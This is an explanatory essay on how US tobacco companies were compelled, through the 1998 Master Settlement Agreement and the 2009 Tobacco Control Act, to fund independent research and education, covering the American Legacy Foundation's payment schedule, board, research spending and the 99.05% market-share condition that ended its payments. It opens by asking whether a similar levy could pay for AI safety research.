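# Compelled tobacco industry funding of independent research, and whether a similar levy could pay for AI safety research

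## Why tobacco companies were made to pay for work they do not control

Since 1998, American cigarette companies have had to pay for research and public education about smoking that other people design and run. The obligation comes mainly from a 1998 legal settlement and a 2009 law. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 ("the settlement"), the largest cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states by agreeing to make payments and limit their marketing. Settlement money created the American Legacy Foundation, a nonprofit that works against youth smoking and has called itself Truth Initiative since 2015. Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates tobacco and bills the industry for the cost. Part of this money supports a group of university research centers.

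The companies that build the most capable AI systems also fund much of the research on those systems' dangers and decide how much outsiders may examine. This is why people ask whether a similar arrangement could pay for AI safety research. A levy, meaning any payment the law requires an industry to make for a stated purpose, might fund this research without letting the companies choose the projects.

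### The industry's own research bodies

Tobacco companies funded research long before anyone forced them to. In 1954, after studies linking cigarettes to cancer had reached the public, the heads of the biggest US companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Their adviser, John W. Hill, ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because funded research could sustain doubt. A 1954 memo from Hill's firm, which ran the Council for its first few years, gave the underlying purpose as "reassurance of the public", a line quoted in *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996), the journal Science's long investigation of the Council and its grantees.

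From the inside, the Council looked like a research funder rather than a public relations office. By 1994 it had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers. A board of established scientists reviewed the applications, and the members who spoke to Science insisted that no company had ever pressured them. One said the board was as clean as any review panel he had sat on. They may well have been right about the ordinary grants. But most of those grants funded work on cancer genes, cell receptors and immunology, which had little obvious connection with the health effects of smoking. The companies still used the grants to defend themselves when families sued over smokers' deaths, by naming the Council's grantees and their institutions. When a Council-funded study in 1979 found more heart disease among smokers than nonsmokers, the Council issued a press release denying that the study suggested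 cause and effect.

Some of the Council's money bypassed the scientific board and funded "special projects" by contract. Federal judge Gladys Kessler's opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) devotes a part to joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed.

The same split was plainer at the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three companies created in 1988 to fund work on indoor air, including secondhand smoke. *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compared the projects that scientists had picked by peer review with those that tobacco executives had awarded directly. The executives' projects were more likely to concern secondhand smoke, support the industry's position, and appear in its arguments against smoking restrictions. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, a chemist at the cigarette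 maker R.J. Reynolds proposed in 1992 that the Center sponsor a nationwide survey of exposure to secondhand smoke so that the industry could use it to oppose smoke-free workplace rules.

Honest review of individual grants was not enough to make these bodies independent, because the companies still decided which fields got money, kept a second channel for funding work they wanted, and could advertise the program as proof of good faith.

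### The lawsuits and the settlement

Smokers had sued cigarette companies for decades and almost always lost, in large part because the companies could argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general began suing on behalf of the states, which had made no such choice but had paid to treat many sick smokers. States pay part of the cost of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, and more than 40 states had followed by late 1998.

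In the lawsuits that the *Master Settlement Agreement* resolved, the states sought to recover medical costs and also made antitrust, consumer protection and negligence claims. They wanted court orders as well as damages, with the aim of reducing smoking among young people. The companies denied every allegation.

Four states (Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas) settled separately with the tobacco companies first. The other 46, along with Washington, DC and five territories, signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998 with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. People often put the price at $206 billion over 25 years, but *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*, from the US Tobacco Atlas, gives $246 billion. The difference is about what the four earlier states had won, so the larger figure probably counts all fifty. The payments continue indefinitely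 after the 25 years.

In exchange, the states permanently dropped their suits and released the companies from the claims behind them. The companies also agreed not to use cartoons in advertising, advertise on billboards, distribute brand-name merchandise, or offer free samples where minors can get them. They admitted no wrongdoing. Under the agreement, no part of any payment counts as a fine or penalty, and each company declares that it signed solely to avoid the expense and risk of further litigation.

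The settlement also closed the industry's research bodies, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, along with its lobby, the Tobacco Institute. It barred the companies from reconstituting the Council "or its function in any form", but did not extend that ban to the other two. The omission mattered because Philip Morris soon opened an External Research Program with a review panel much like the Center's. Tobacco Tactics, in *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)*, cites the tobacco control advocates Elisa Tong and Stanton Glantz, who argue that the Center had in effect come back under a new name. Philip Morris shut the program in 2008.

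By then a federal court had widened the ban. The US Justice Department had brought its own case in 1999 under a racketeering law, and Judge Kessler found that in the 1950s the companies had begun a joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease that they acknowledged in internal documents. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* (2006) bars the companies it covers from reconstituting the "form or function" of any of the three bodies, though they may still lobby. In 2009 an appeals court affirmed part of Kessler's decision and vacated part of it.

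Closing those bodies left nothing in their place. The settlement prohibits the companies from agreeing with one another to suppress research on smoking and health, but under the same clause they have no duty to conduct research themselves. New research and public education had to come from the foundation, which the companies would pay for and the states' representatives would set up. Formally, the companies made these payments not as donors but "at the direction and on behalf of" the states, and they disclaimed responsibility for whatever the foundation did. The much larger sums paid to the states themselves came with no rule about how to spend them.

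### What the 2009 law added

After the settlement, cigarettes still had no federal regulator. The FDA had tried to regulate them in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the power. The Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA that power and created the Center for Tobacco Products inside it. The industry pays the Center's whole cost through user fees, which are charges that a statute sets on regulated companies to fund their regulator's work. Because the law requires these fees, they did not depend on a state lawsuit or the companies' consent. Some of the money goes through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to universities.

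The main dates are these:

- 1954: The companies found what becomes the Council for Tobacco Research.
- 1964: The US Surgeon General's report sets out the health hazards of smoking.
- 1988: Three companies create the Center for Indoor Air Research.
- 1994: Mississippi files the first state lawsuit.
- 1997–1998: Four states settle separately.
- November 1998: The companies and 46 states sign the Master Settlement Agreement.
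- March 1999: The first payments for the foundation fall due.
- 2003: The last of five scheduled payments for the foundation's public education fund falls due.
- 2006: A federal court rules against the companies in the racketeering case.
- 2009: Congress passes the Tobacco Control Act.
- 2013: The FDA and NIH fund the first Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science, the university centers that fee money supports.

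### Voluntary money and three kinds of compulsion

One scientist who had taken the industry's grants asked the journal Science why the companies should not pay for the research rather than the taxpayer. This is a fair question, and a levy can make the companies pay while putting someone else in charge. A company that gives voluntarily can pick the recipient, publicize the gift and stop when the results become awkward, whereas a levy makes it pay whether or not it likes the results. But compulsion alone does not make the research independent, because a law could force companies to pay and still let them choose the projects. The law also has to deny them control over the research.

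Tobacco companies also still fund research voluntarily. Braun and colleagues counted 166 scientific articles with tobacco industry funding worldwide in 2009 and 413 in 2021. The largest single sponsor was China's state tobacco company. Compelled funding in the United States has therefore developed alongside voluntary funding rather than replacing it.

The compulsion itself has taken three legal forms.

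The tobacco companies' payments can be called compulsory even though they come from a settlement, which is a contract, and the companies acknowledged in writing that they had entered it voluntarily. They signed while facing more than 40 lawsuits, and once they had signed, a court could order them to comply and punish them for contempt if they refused. Their consent also gave the states a protection that a statute could not, because the companies conceded that some terms might otherwise raise constitutional challenges and waived those challenges for the purposes of the agreement. The drawback of a settlement is that the payer can bargain over the amount, what the recipient may do with the money, and when the payments end. The method also works only against an industry that has something to fear in court.

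A fee requires a statute, but not a lawsuit or a finding of wrongdoing. The usual justification is that regulated companies should bear the cost of regulating them, so research paid for by a fee has to serve the regulator's work in some way. The legislature that imposes the fee can rewrite or repeal it.

A tax is the funding method least tied to a particular use. Legislatures tax cigarettes to raise revenue or discourage smoking, and the money goes into the general budget unless a law reserves it for something. In 1988, California voters approved an extra tax of 25 cents a pack and reserved some of the revenue for research. A tax can raise a great deal of money, but legislators will be tempted to spend it on other things in later budgets.

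Tobacco in Australia (2024), an online reference work, describes an assessment of four models for tobacco industry funding of research: a dedicated tax or license fee, contributions under a court order, voluntary contributions through an independent third party, and voluntary contributions straight to universities. The eight criteria included an independent research agenda, freedom to publish, protection against conflicts of interest, and how much good publicity the industry would gain. No model did well on all eight. The two voluntary models were the most feasible but the least acceptable to people in public health. Their feasibility is unsurprising, since companies can start a voluntary program whenever they please, while the other two models need a legislature or a court.

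### Research and public education

Much of the compelled money went to public education and advertising rather than research. Before adjustments, the settlement scheduled $250 million over ten years for the foundation's general purposes and $1.45 billion over five years for a fund restricted to those two uses. The foundation's functions included research, but mostly on the practical questions of what leads young people to smoke and which programs stop them. The FDA has likewise spent fee money on both university science and advertising campaigns.

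Advertising and research need separate treatment because an advertising campaign aims to change behavior, so an evaluator can look for its effect in smoking rates within a few years. Research may take a decade to matter, and its value depends on whether other scientists trust it. An advertisement that attacks cigarette makers with their own money is also an obvious target for a lawsuit. A toxicology grant rarely is, and the less visible danger there is who sets the research agenda. If the foundation's advertisements kept teenagers from smoking, that is good evidence for compelled funding of advertising, but much weaker evidence that compelled funding would produce good science.

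### What to ask of a levy

Five questions apply to any levy, whatever the industry.

- Who pays? The law may name the company, but the cigarette makers raised their prices as soon as they had signed the settlement, so smokers carried much of the cost. A levy can also miss companies that never signed or that fall outside its definitions.
- How much, and by what formula? A fixed sum, a share of the market and a charge per pack behave very differently when sales fall.
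- Who decides what the money is for? This covers the choice of individual projects and also the choice of field, where the Council for Tobacco Research was weakest.
- What may the recipient not do? The settlement, for instance, bars the foundation from lobbying.
- What can end the payments, and can the payer bring that about?

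## How the 1998 settlement set up and paid for the American Legacy Foundation

Section VI of the *Master Settlement Agreement* contains most of the rules on what the companies would pay the foundation, who would govern it and how it could spend the money. The agreement required the National Association of Attorneys General to set up a charity with two purposes: to study and reduce smoking and substance abuse among young people, and to study the diseases that tobacco causes and help prevent them through education. The charity was founded in March 1999 and later took the name American Legacy Foundation.

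### The payment schedule

The companies owed the foundation two sets of payments, both due on March 31: base payments for its general work, and larger ones for the restricted fund, called the National Public Education Fund. Before adjustments, the schedule in millions of dollars was:

| Year | Base payment | Education fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 25 | 250 | 275 |
| 2000 to 2003, each year | 25 | 300 | 325 |
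| 2004 to 2008, each year | 25 | none | 25 |
| All ten years | 250 | 1,450 | 1,700 |

The settlement's wording supports a count of ten base payments, one on March 31, 1999, and one on the same date in each of the next nine years. This fits a mid-2003 report in Youth Today, a newspaper for people who work with young people, that the base payments had five more years to run. It also fits the end of the companies' contributions in 2008. In a later case about the foundation's advertisements, the Delaware Supreme Court repeated a lower court's statement that the base payments ran for nine years. The number of payments was not in dispute in that case, and the lower court probably overlooked the first one.

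A parallel settlement with makers of smokeless tobacco added about $7.4 million a year. Payments to the education fund could continue after 2003 only if the companies that signed the settlement kept 99.05% of the cigarette market.

### From the companies to the foundation

Section VI of the settlement divided the $300 million due in March 2000 among the four original signatories by "relative market share", meaning each company's share of the cigarettes that the four had shipped in the United States the year before. The companies reported their shipments to a data firm, and an independent auditor did the calculations. A company that had shipped a quarter of the cigarettes would owe $75 million before adjustments. Each company owed only its own share, even if another failed to pay.

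The auditor also adjusted the education payments after the first. The inflation adjustment raised them, while the volume adjustment lowered them as cigarette shipments fell. If the foundation succeeded in reducing smoking, it would therefore reduce its own income, although the base payments were exempt from every adjustment. In practice the two adjustments roughly canceled out. Youth Today put the last large payment, in 2003, at $307.9 million, less than 3% above the scheduled amount.

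The companies paid an escrow agent, who held the money until the settlement was final in enough states. It became final in a state once the state's court had approved it and dismissed the state's lawsuit, and no appeal remained. The base payments and the first education payment could be released once the settlement was final in one state, so the foundation could start work early. The later education payments, which made up most of the education money, had to wait until it was final in states that together held 80% of the shares in the settlement money.

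A state could withdraw from Section VI if its own law did not allow it to take part. The companies still owed the full amount unless every state withdrew.

Formally, the companies paid on the states' behalf and disclaimed responsibility for the foundation. According to Youth Today, the Internal Revenue Service classed the foundation as a public charity because so much of its money had formally come from governments.

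### Who sits on the board

The foundation has eleven directors. The national associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each choose two of their own members. Those six then choose the other five. Four of the five must have expertise in medicine, child psychology or public health, and the fifth must have expertise in public health.

This protects the foundation from the companies, which have no seat, no right to nominate anyone and no veto. It also offers some protection from the states, since no single state or branch of government can pick a majority. But elected politicians hold six of the eleven seats and also choose the experts. Their states were collecting much larger sums from the same companies, so the states had a financial interest in the industry's survival. Section VI sets no conflict-of-interest rule for directors and reserves no seat for a working researcher.

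Politicians from both parties have served on the board. The past directors that Youth Today listed in 2009 included the Republican governors Linda Lingle and Jon Huntsman and the Democratic governors Janet Napolitano and Thomas Carper. Idaho's attorney general, Lawrence Wasden, joined in 2004 and later became chairman, as Legal Newsline's *Idaho AG named chairman of anti-tobacco group* reported. Keeping elected officials engaged may have been harder than recruiting them, since the board had no sitting governor and two empty seats in 2009.

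The board also had little supervision. A lawyer for the association of attorneys general told Youth Today that the courts overseeing the settlement never had jurisdiction over the foundation. The companies had more leverage than the public, because the Delaware Supreme Court held that they could sue the foundation for breaking the settlement's terms, including its ban on vilifying them.

### What the foundation may and may not do

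Section VI of the *Master Settlement Agreement* lists eleven functions for the foundation, starting with a sustained national advertising and education campaign. Others include developing model advertisements, school lessons, standards for programs that help people quit, and training for parents.

The foundation's research functions are narrower. It commissions and funds studies of what leads young people to smoke or misuse drugs, and keeps a public library of them. It monitors youth smoking, especially why the rate rises or fails to fall. It must also test whether its model programs work.

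The settlement indirectly limits how much the foundation can spend on research, though it sets no research budget. The education fund can pay only for the national campaign and for grants to states and local governments that run similar ones. The foundation therefore had to pay for commissioned research from the base payments, about 15% of the scheduled money, or from income outside the settlement. The companies and the states fixed this split before the foundation had a board or staff who could say what research it needed.

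The foundation may not lobby or take part in politics, including by supporting or opposing candidates or ballot measures. This ban covers all of its money, while the ban on vilification covers only the education fund. The foundation could pay for a study showing that higher cigarette taxes reduce teenage smoking, but it could not campaign for a ballot measure to raise those taxes.

Michael Siegel, a public health professor who followed the foundation's finances, accused it of paying a "front group" to lobby in a lawsuit for more money for its advertising. Youth Today reported the allegation but did not confirm it. Arguing for money in court is not usually considered lobbying, so the payment may not have broken the rule even if Siegel was right about it.

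### How much went to research

Youth Today's *Who Gets Legacy's Grants* (2009) used tax returns to count about $126 million in grants from fiscal 2000 to 2007. At least $27 million of that, roughly a fifth, went to research and evaluation. In mid-2003 the newspaper had counted nearly $3 million in research grants, so much of the $27 million either came later or paid for evaluating programs. The advertising campaign cost $125.4 million in fiscal 2001 alone.

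Those grant figures leave out research by the foundation's own staff, which appears in its later accounts. The American Legacy Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2014) records $5.4 million for research and evaluation and $4.5 million for the foundation's research arm, the Schroeder Research Institute, in the year to June 2014. Together these made up 16% of all spending, up from 14% the year before. The foundation spent nearly three times as much, $28.8 million, on counter-marketing, communications and government affairs, which the accounts combine.

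By then the foundation was funding itself from its investments, and the settlement brought in only $126,000 that year. Section VI let it invest the education money and set no deadline for spending it. The board set aside a third of the companies' payments from the start, and an executive told Youth Today in 2003 that the foundation spent only about half of what it took in. By June 2014 it had net assets of $1.11 billion.

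Some people thought the foundation was saving too much. A former anti-tobacco activist complained to Youth Today that nobody had said it had to exist forever. Its president, Cheryl Healton, answered that opposing the tobacco industry was "a marathon and not a sprint". The savings let the foundation keep doing research after the companies stopped paying, but they also tied its budget to the markets. In 2009, its first year without company money and a bad year for investors, it was phasing out its grants for outside research. The foundation, by then called Truth Initiative, lost $5.9 million on its investments in the year to June 2016 and ended the year with net assets of $931 million (Truth Initiative, 2016).

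### The tobacco documents archive

The settlement required the companies to post documents from the lawsuits on their own websites, but only until June 2010. They could withhold anything they still claimed was privileged or a trade secret. To keep the documents public after that date, the foundation paid the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to build a permanent archive.

California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online* reports that the grant also paid for a center to study the documents and train scholars. Youth Today found payments to the university of $4.7 million in fiscal 2001 and $3.3 million in fiscal 2003. It listed them as sponsorships and contributions, so they were probably in addition to the $27 million in research grants.

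The archive began with 40 million pages that the companies had given to the association of attorneys general, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. By 2011 it held 79 million pages, and UCSF (2011) expected the companies to pay another $6.25 million for it under an order that the court in the federal racketeering case had yet to approve.

This was a good use of compelled money because its value did not depend on which research projects the foundation chose. The companies cannot take the documents down, and anyone can search them for evidence on questions the foundation never thought to fund.

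### Grantees who also take tobacco money

The American Legacy Foundation refused to fund applicants who were "in current receipt of any grant monies or in-kind contribution" from a tobacco company. It also expected grantees to accept no such money during their grants. The wording appears in the foundation's *Accepting Tobacco Industry Funding for Research* (2003), which the public health researcher Joanna Cohen wrote for a workshop it co-sponsored.

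The reach of a rule against grantees taking tobacco money depends largely on who counts as the applicant. At the University of California, for example, research awards go to the university as a corporation, not to the individual scientist. If the rule bound the whole university, it could stop a biologist from taking Philip Morris money because a colleague elsewhere in the university had a grant from an anti-smoking charity.

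The university's faculty senate objected to such conditions in its *Report on Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (Pitts, 2004), where it named the foundation as one of the funders that had tried to impose them. The senate argued that the conditions limit where researchers can seek funding, and therefore what they can study, and interfere with the university's right to govern itself. The American Association of University Professors had taken the same view. The university had already turned down a $500,000 renewal from a foundation the senate did not name, because the terms would have bound every member of the faculty.

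Cohen's paper also presents the opposing argument that academic freedom has never been absolute, since universities already accept limits on research such as ethics review and conflict-of-interest rules. Disclosure and ethical guidelines, the usual safeguards, also do little about what Cohen calls "distracting research" because they do not cover the choice of topic. Such research consists of sound studies of other causes of disease that draw attention away from smoking.

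Siegel made a different complaint, that it was hypocritical for the foundation to turn researchers away for taking tobacco money when its own money came from tobacco companies. But the companies had no say in what the foundation funded, whereas they could choose who got their own grants. Siegel was more persuasive when he criticized the foundation for working with Time Warner, Condé Nast and Hearst, all of which, he said, relied heavily on tobacco advertising.

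The academic-freedom objection is strong against a rule that binds a whole university, but much weaker against one that binds only the scientist who applies. Other funders had used both kinds of rule. The National Cancer Institute of Canada did not fund researchers who took tobacco money themselves, while Australian cancer councils did not fund anyone whose institution had a tobacco-funded member.

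The University of California considered its own ban on tobacco funding in 2007, when it had about 19 active grants from Philip Morris worth $15.8 million. The *Systemwide Review of The Regents' Proposed RE-89* (Bertero-Barceló, 2007) records supporters' argument that the industry used the good research it funded to lend credibility to the rest. The university instead required proposals to pass scientific peer review before they went to a tobacco company. Peer review may catch weak science, but it had not made the Council for Tobacco Research independent.

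Cohen suggested that the best way to fund studies of new tobacco products might be for the industry to pay for a neutral organization that would judge the proposals and distribute the money itself.

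## The market-share condition that ended the foundation's payments after 2003

The last scheduled payment to the education fund fell due in March 2003. Section IX(e) of the *Master Settlement Agreement* also provided for the four original signatories to pay the foundation a further $300 million every April from 2004, indefinitely, to continue the national campaign. Each payment was due only if the participating manufacturers had together held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market in the previous calendar year. They fell short of that share every year, so the foundation never received any of this money.

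### A cliff at 99.05%

The condition did not allow for partial payments. In a market of 400 billion cigarettes, about the size of the US market in 2003, companies outside the settlement could sell 3.8 billion and the foundation would still get its $300 million, before adjustments for inflation and sales volume. If they sold slightly more, the foundation would get nothing.

The companies that took part in the settlement held 99.58% of the market in 1997, according to figures that Judge Charles Ramos (2006) cited in *State of New York v Morris*. Other companies held the remaining 0.42%, and in a market of 400 billion cigarettes they could add only about 2.1 billion before the foundation lost the payment.

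They passed that point almost immediately. *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023), published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), lists the official shares from 1999 onward. It calculates them in two ways, counting either 0.0325 or 0.09 ounces of loose tobacco for hand-rolled cigarettes as one cigarette, and the choice changes the result.

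| Sales year | Participating manufacturers (0.0325 oz) | Outsiders (0.0325 oz) | Outsiders (0.09 oz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 96.16% | 3.84% | 1.59% |
| 2000 | 96.63% | 3.37% | 3.05% |
| 2001 | 95.53% | 4.47% | 3.86% |
| 2002 | 93.06% | 6.94% | 5.61% |
| 2003 | 91.64% | 8.36% | 5.87% |

On either count, companies outside the settlement held more than the 0.95% limit in each of these years. In 2003, the first year that mattered for Section IX(e), their market share was nearly nine times the limit on one count and about six times on the other. The outsiders' share was over the limit even though some forty smaller companies had signed the settlement by early 2006, which moved their sales to the participating side.

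### Why the outside brands grew

The signatories raised their prices to pay for the settlement, which made it easier for cheaper brands to compete. Wholesale list prices rose nearly 80% between the settlement and May 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Gordon Fairclough that the anti-smoking activist Bill Godshall (2001) reposted in *Legacy Funding to End in 2003*. Some discount brands sold for as little as $1 a pack, while the major brands averaged more than $3. Companies that hadn't signed the settlement could also advertise in ways it barred signatories from using. S&M Brands in Virginia, for example, promoted its Bailey's cigarettes on T-shirts and baseball caps.

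Starting a cigarette company was cheap. Alex Hemani, a former convenience store owner, put just over $1 million of savings into a small factory near Dallas. Another newcomer, CigTec, bought 30-year-old machines from a factory that was closing in Nicaragua and within a year was making 69 million cigarettes a month. Three factories that size could have used up the room under the limit.

Brown & Williamson, a signatory, helped Star Scientific grow by making two-thirds of the discount cigarettes Star sold. Star was then the largest company that had not signed the agreement. Brown & Williamson earned money on the contract, while Star's sales reduced the signatories' combined market share, which lowered what they all owed. A California official accused Brown & Williamson of "aiding and abetting" Star in subverting the agreement. The company denied this and said it was simply making up for lost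 business, which is plausible, since its own sales had fallen by 35% in a little over two years.

The condition also cut off the money just when a flood of $1 packs gave a reason to spend more on prevention. Oklahoma's attorney general pointed out to Fairclough that teenagers are especially sensitive to price. The small companies replied that their plain brands did not appeal to status-conscious teenagers.

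### How the states protected their own payments

The annual payments to the states also fall when non-participating manufacturers gain market share, but they shrink gradually instead of ending. To calculate this reduction, called the non-participating manufacturer adjustment, an auditor takes the participating manufacturers' market share in 1997 and subtracts two percentage points, then subtracts their share in the payment's reference year. Each point of the remaining loss cuts the payment by 3%. Once that loss passes 16⅔ points and the cut has reached 50%, the reduction grows more slowly, and it reaches 100% only if the participating manufacturers sell nothing.

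For 2003 sales the calculation ran as follows, using the figures in Ramos:

- The share fell from 99.58% to 91.63%, a drop of 7.95 points.
- After the two-point allowance, the loss was 5.95 points.
- Multiplied by three, this gave a cut of just under 18%, worth about $1.14 billion.

If the same formula had applied to the foundation, it would have lost a little over $53 million of its $300 million that year.

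Even a large loss of market share costs the states money only if a firm of economists finds that the settlement's burdens on the signatories were "a significant factor" in the loss. For 2003 the economists attributed 3 to 3.5 points of the drop to the settlement and proposed to call that significant. New York objected, and Ramos ruled in March 2006 that the economists also had to leave out the first two points of settlement-related loss, which left only 1 to 1.5 points. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State attorneys generals to guard tobacco funds* (2006) reported later that month that the economists still stood by their finding.

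A state can still escape the cut if it has passed an escrow law and "diligently enforced" it. The settlement includes a model law, which requires a cigarette company that sells in the state to either join the settlement or deposit money in escrow for each cigarette sold, at a rate meant to match what signatories pay. The company keeps the interest and can reclaim anything above what it would have owed as a signatory. It gets the rest back after 25 years unless the money has gone to pay a judgment or settlement. The law is meant to remove the price advantage of companies that don't join and to make sure they have money if someone sues them later.

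States had a strong incentive to pass the law because those that qualify for the exemption shift their share of the cut onto those that do not. In the North Dakota Legislature's *1999 House Standing Committee Minutes* (1999), the state's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, who had helped negotiate this part of the settlement, gave legislators an example. She assumed a national reduction of 6%, or about $504 million, and that every state except North Dakota, California, Colorado and Wyoming had passed the law. Those four would absorb the whole reduction, and North Dakota's payment would fall 41%, from $30.7 million to $18.2 million. If a state passed the model law and a court later struck it down, the state could lose no more than 65% of its payment.

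The escrow laws did not stop companies outside the settlement from growing. By 2001 at least six states had sued companies that failed to make their deposits. Star paid $13.1 million into escrow for 2000, but it was shifting its sales to the four states that had settled separately, where it owed no deposits. Some attorneys general suspected that many of the cigarettes sold there ended up in other states.

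The laws gave the states a basis for argument, but the settlement does not define diligent enforcement, as the law firm Troutman pointed out, and the states and the tobacco companies have fought over it for years. They resolved their disputes about 1999 to 2002, but the one about 2003 went to arbitration. Nineteen states and territories reached their own deal with the companies, recorded in JAMS's *Stipulated Partial Settlement and Award*. The arbitrators did not rule until September 2013, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Decides MSA Diligent Enforcement Disputes* (2013). NAAG's *OPM and SPM Maximum Potential NPM Adjustments* (2025) puts the potential reduction for 2024 sales at $1.69 billion.

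The foundation had none of these protections. Section IX(e) does not exempt the first two percentage points of lost share, and it applies whether or not the settlement caused the loss. The foundation could not pass an escrow law or make a company join the settlement, and diligent enforcement by the states would not restore its payment. The attorneys general negotiated both provisions and protected the states' money far better than the foundation's.

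### Did the companies see it coming?

In a note above the Journal article, Godshall wrote that the industry had "correctly anticipated" that outsiders would exceed the limit by 2003. He offered no evidence, and he gave the limit as 0.05% rather than 0.95%.

There is better evidence that the companies expected new competitors in general. California Healthline's *Tobacco Companies Seek To Reduce Settlement Payments* quotes a later Journal report that the companies had obtained the reduction in the states' payments because they were worried about losing sales to upstarts "that they expected to come into the market". The contract also includes a formula for losing more than 16 points of market share, so the companies must have considered that they might lose some. But the states agreed to that formula too, so both sides had considered the possibility, and the formula is not evidence that the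 companies kept it secret.

The states' negotiators later said that the scale of the competition had surprised them. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, told the Journal in 2001 that "it didn't occur to us" newcomers could gain so much. She had not realized how little capital it took to start a cigarette company. This may explain why the states underestimated the risk to their own payments, but it explains Section IX(e) less well, because under that section outsiders could end the foundation's payments without a large gain in market share.

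The states' own papers from the time suggest that they were not relying on payments after 2003. A summary written for the attorneys general in November 1998 and attached to the North Dakota Legislature's records said that further funding depended on "the number of tobacco product manufacturers" that joined. The test was actually market share, but the summary did show that the money was conditional. The accompanying payment table showed nothing for the education fund after 2003.

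The example in Heitkamp's testimony assumed that the four original signatories had held 97.5% of the market in 1997. In March 1999 she told state senators that the escrow bill concerned about 2% of the market. If those figures were roughly right, the four companies could not have met the 99.05% condition on their own. They would have needed most of their small competitors to sign, and then almost no new companies to enter the business.

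Section IX(e) may therefore have begun as a reward for getting nearly the whole industry to join, which the summary describes as an early goal of the talks. Both the companies and the states had good reason to think the reward would never fall due. This does not show that the companies chose 99.05% to shut down the foundation's advertising. Even without such a plan, the price increases that paid for the settlement were enough to bring in the competitors whose sales ended the payments.

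### Living on reserves

Youth Today reported in 2003 that the education fund had supplied about 80% of the foundation's income. Cheryl Healton, the foundation's president, publicly asked the companies to keep paying "not because they're required to but because it's the just thing to do." A spokeswoman for Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, replied that Altria had honored its obligations and had recently paid $5 billion to the states. She suggested the foundation seek some of that money.

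This offered little, since the foundation estimated that the states were putting only about 5% of their payments into tobacco control. The foundation's base payments and the smokeless tobacco money, together $32.4 million a year, would continue through 2008, but the companies did not have to replace the rest.

The foundation survived on money it had saved from the start, and by 2002 it had assets of $743.3 million. Executives planned to cut the operating budget from about $158 million to $125 million in 2005 and $100 million in 2006. One of them, Chris Cullen, called the change "a moment of evolution" rather than a crisis and said the reserves would keep programs and grants running "in perpetuity".

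Even so, funding cuts and a lawsuit had hampered the foundation's advertising campaign by 2006, and the foundation was still looking for money to replace the lost payments, according to Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*.

The market never came close to meeting the condition. By NAAG's figures, outsiders' share dipped to 5.7% in 2007 and then climbed above 10% in 2021. If the condition had held throughout, the companies would have owed 23 further payments by April 2026, or $6.9 billion before adjustments. The volume adjustment would have reduced that sum as shipments fell. The four original companies and their successors shipped 409 billion cigarettes in 1999 but only 110 billion in 2025, according to NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market* (2026). The inflation adjustment would have offset part of that reduction.

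Truth Initiative, as the foundation is now called, still spends about as much as its executives planned for in 2006, though inflation has made that money worth much less. In the year to June 2025 it had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $109.7 million, according to Impala's financial profile, *Truth Initiative Foundation*. It ended the year with assets of $676.3 million, 84% of them in investments, and liabilities of $100.1 million.

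That left net assets of $576.2 million, little more than half of what the foundation had in 2014. At the 2025 rate of loss, they would last about ten years. Revenue figures for nonprofits often leave out unrealized investment gains, so the money may last longer, but expecting it to last "in perpetuity" now looks optimistic.

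## The ban on vilification and Lorillard's lawsuit

The foundation could spend its education money only on the addictiveness of tobacco products, their health effects and their social costs. Section VI(h) of the settlement also barred it from using that money for a "personal attack on, or vilification of," any person, company or government agency, "whether individually or collectively". The settlement defines neither term. In 2002 Lorillard, one of the four original signatories, accused the foundation of breaking this rule, and the two spent more than four years in court over what the words meant.

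The ban was a response to one advertisement, "Demon Awards", from a youth campaign called "Truth" that Florida launched in 1998 after settling with the companies separately. In the advertisement, tobacco wins a prize for the most deaths in a year at an Oscars-style ceremony, beating murder, suicide and illegal drugs. Tobacco executives, Hitler and Stalin applaud. The foundation acknowledged that the companies had negotiated the ban only because of this advertisement, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's 2005 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *American Legacy Foundation v. Lorillard Tobacco Company*.

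### Why the ban affected the most promising messages

The foundation wanted to make advertisements in the style of Florida's campaign, so it hired that campaign's director and advertising agency and kept the name "truth".

Its president, Cheryl Healton, explained the reasoning in sworn testimony for the federal racketeering case, published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. Cheryl G. Healton* (2005). A panel of youth marketing experts at Columbia University had advised that a campaign should tell teenagers that adults were manipulating them, had lied to them and were withholding information, and that simply telling them not to smoke would not work. The Delaware Supreme Court later accepted much the same point. Citing a 1998 article by Lisa Goldman and Stanton Glantz, it said that messages about manipulative marketing work best on rebellious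 young people, who are otherwise the most likely to start smoking.

The evidence was less settled than the court implied. Multinational Monitor's *Big Tobacco Goes on Offense* called it mixed in 2000, but concluded that advertisements portraying the industry as deceitful had generally done best. Still, the foundation had good reason to want this kind of message, and it is hard to tell teenagers that they have been manipulated without identifying who manipulated them.

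### The advertisements withdrawn in 2000

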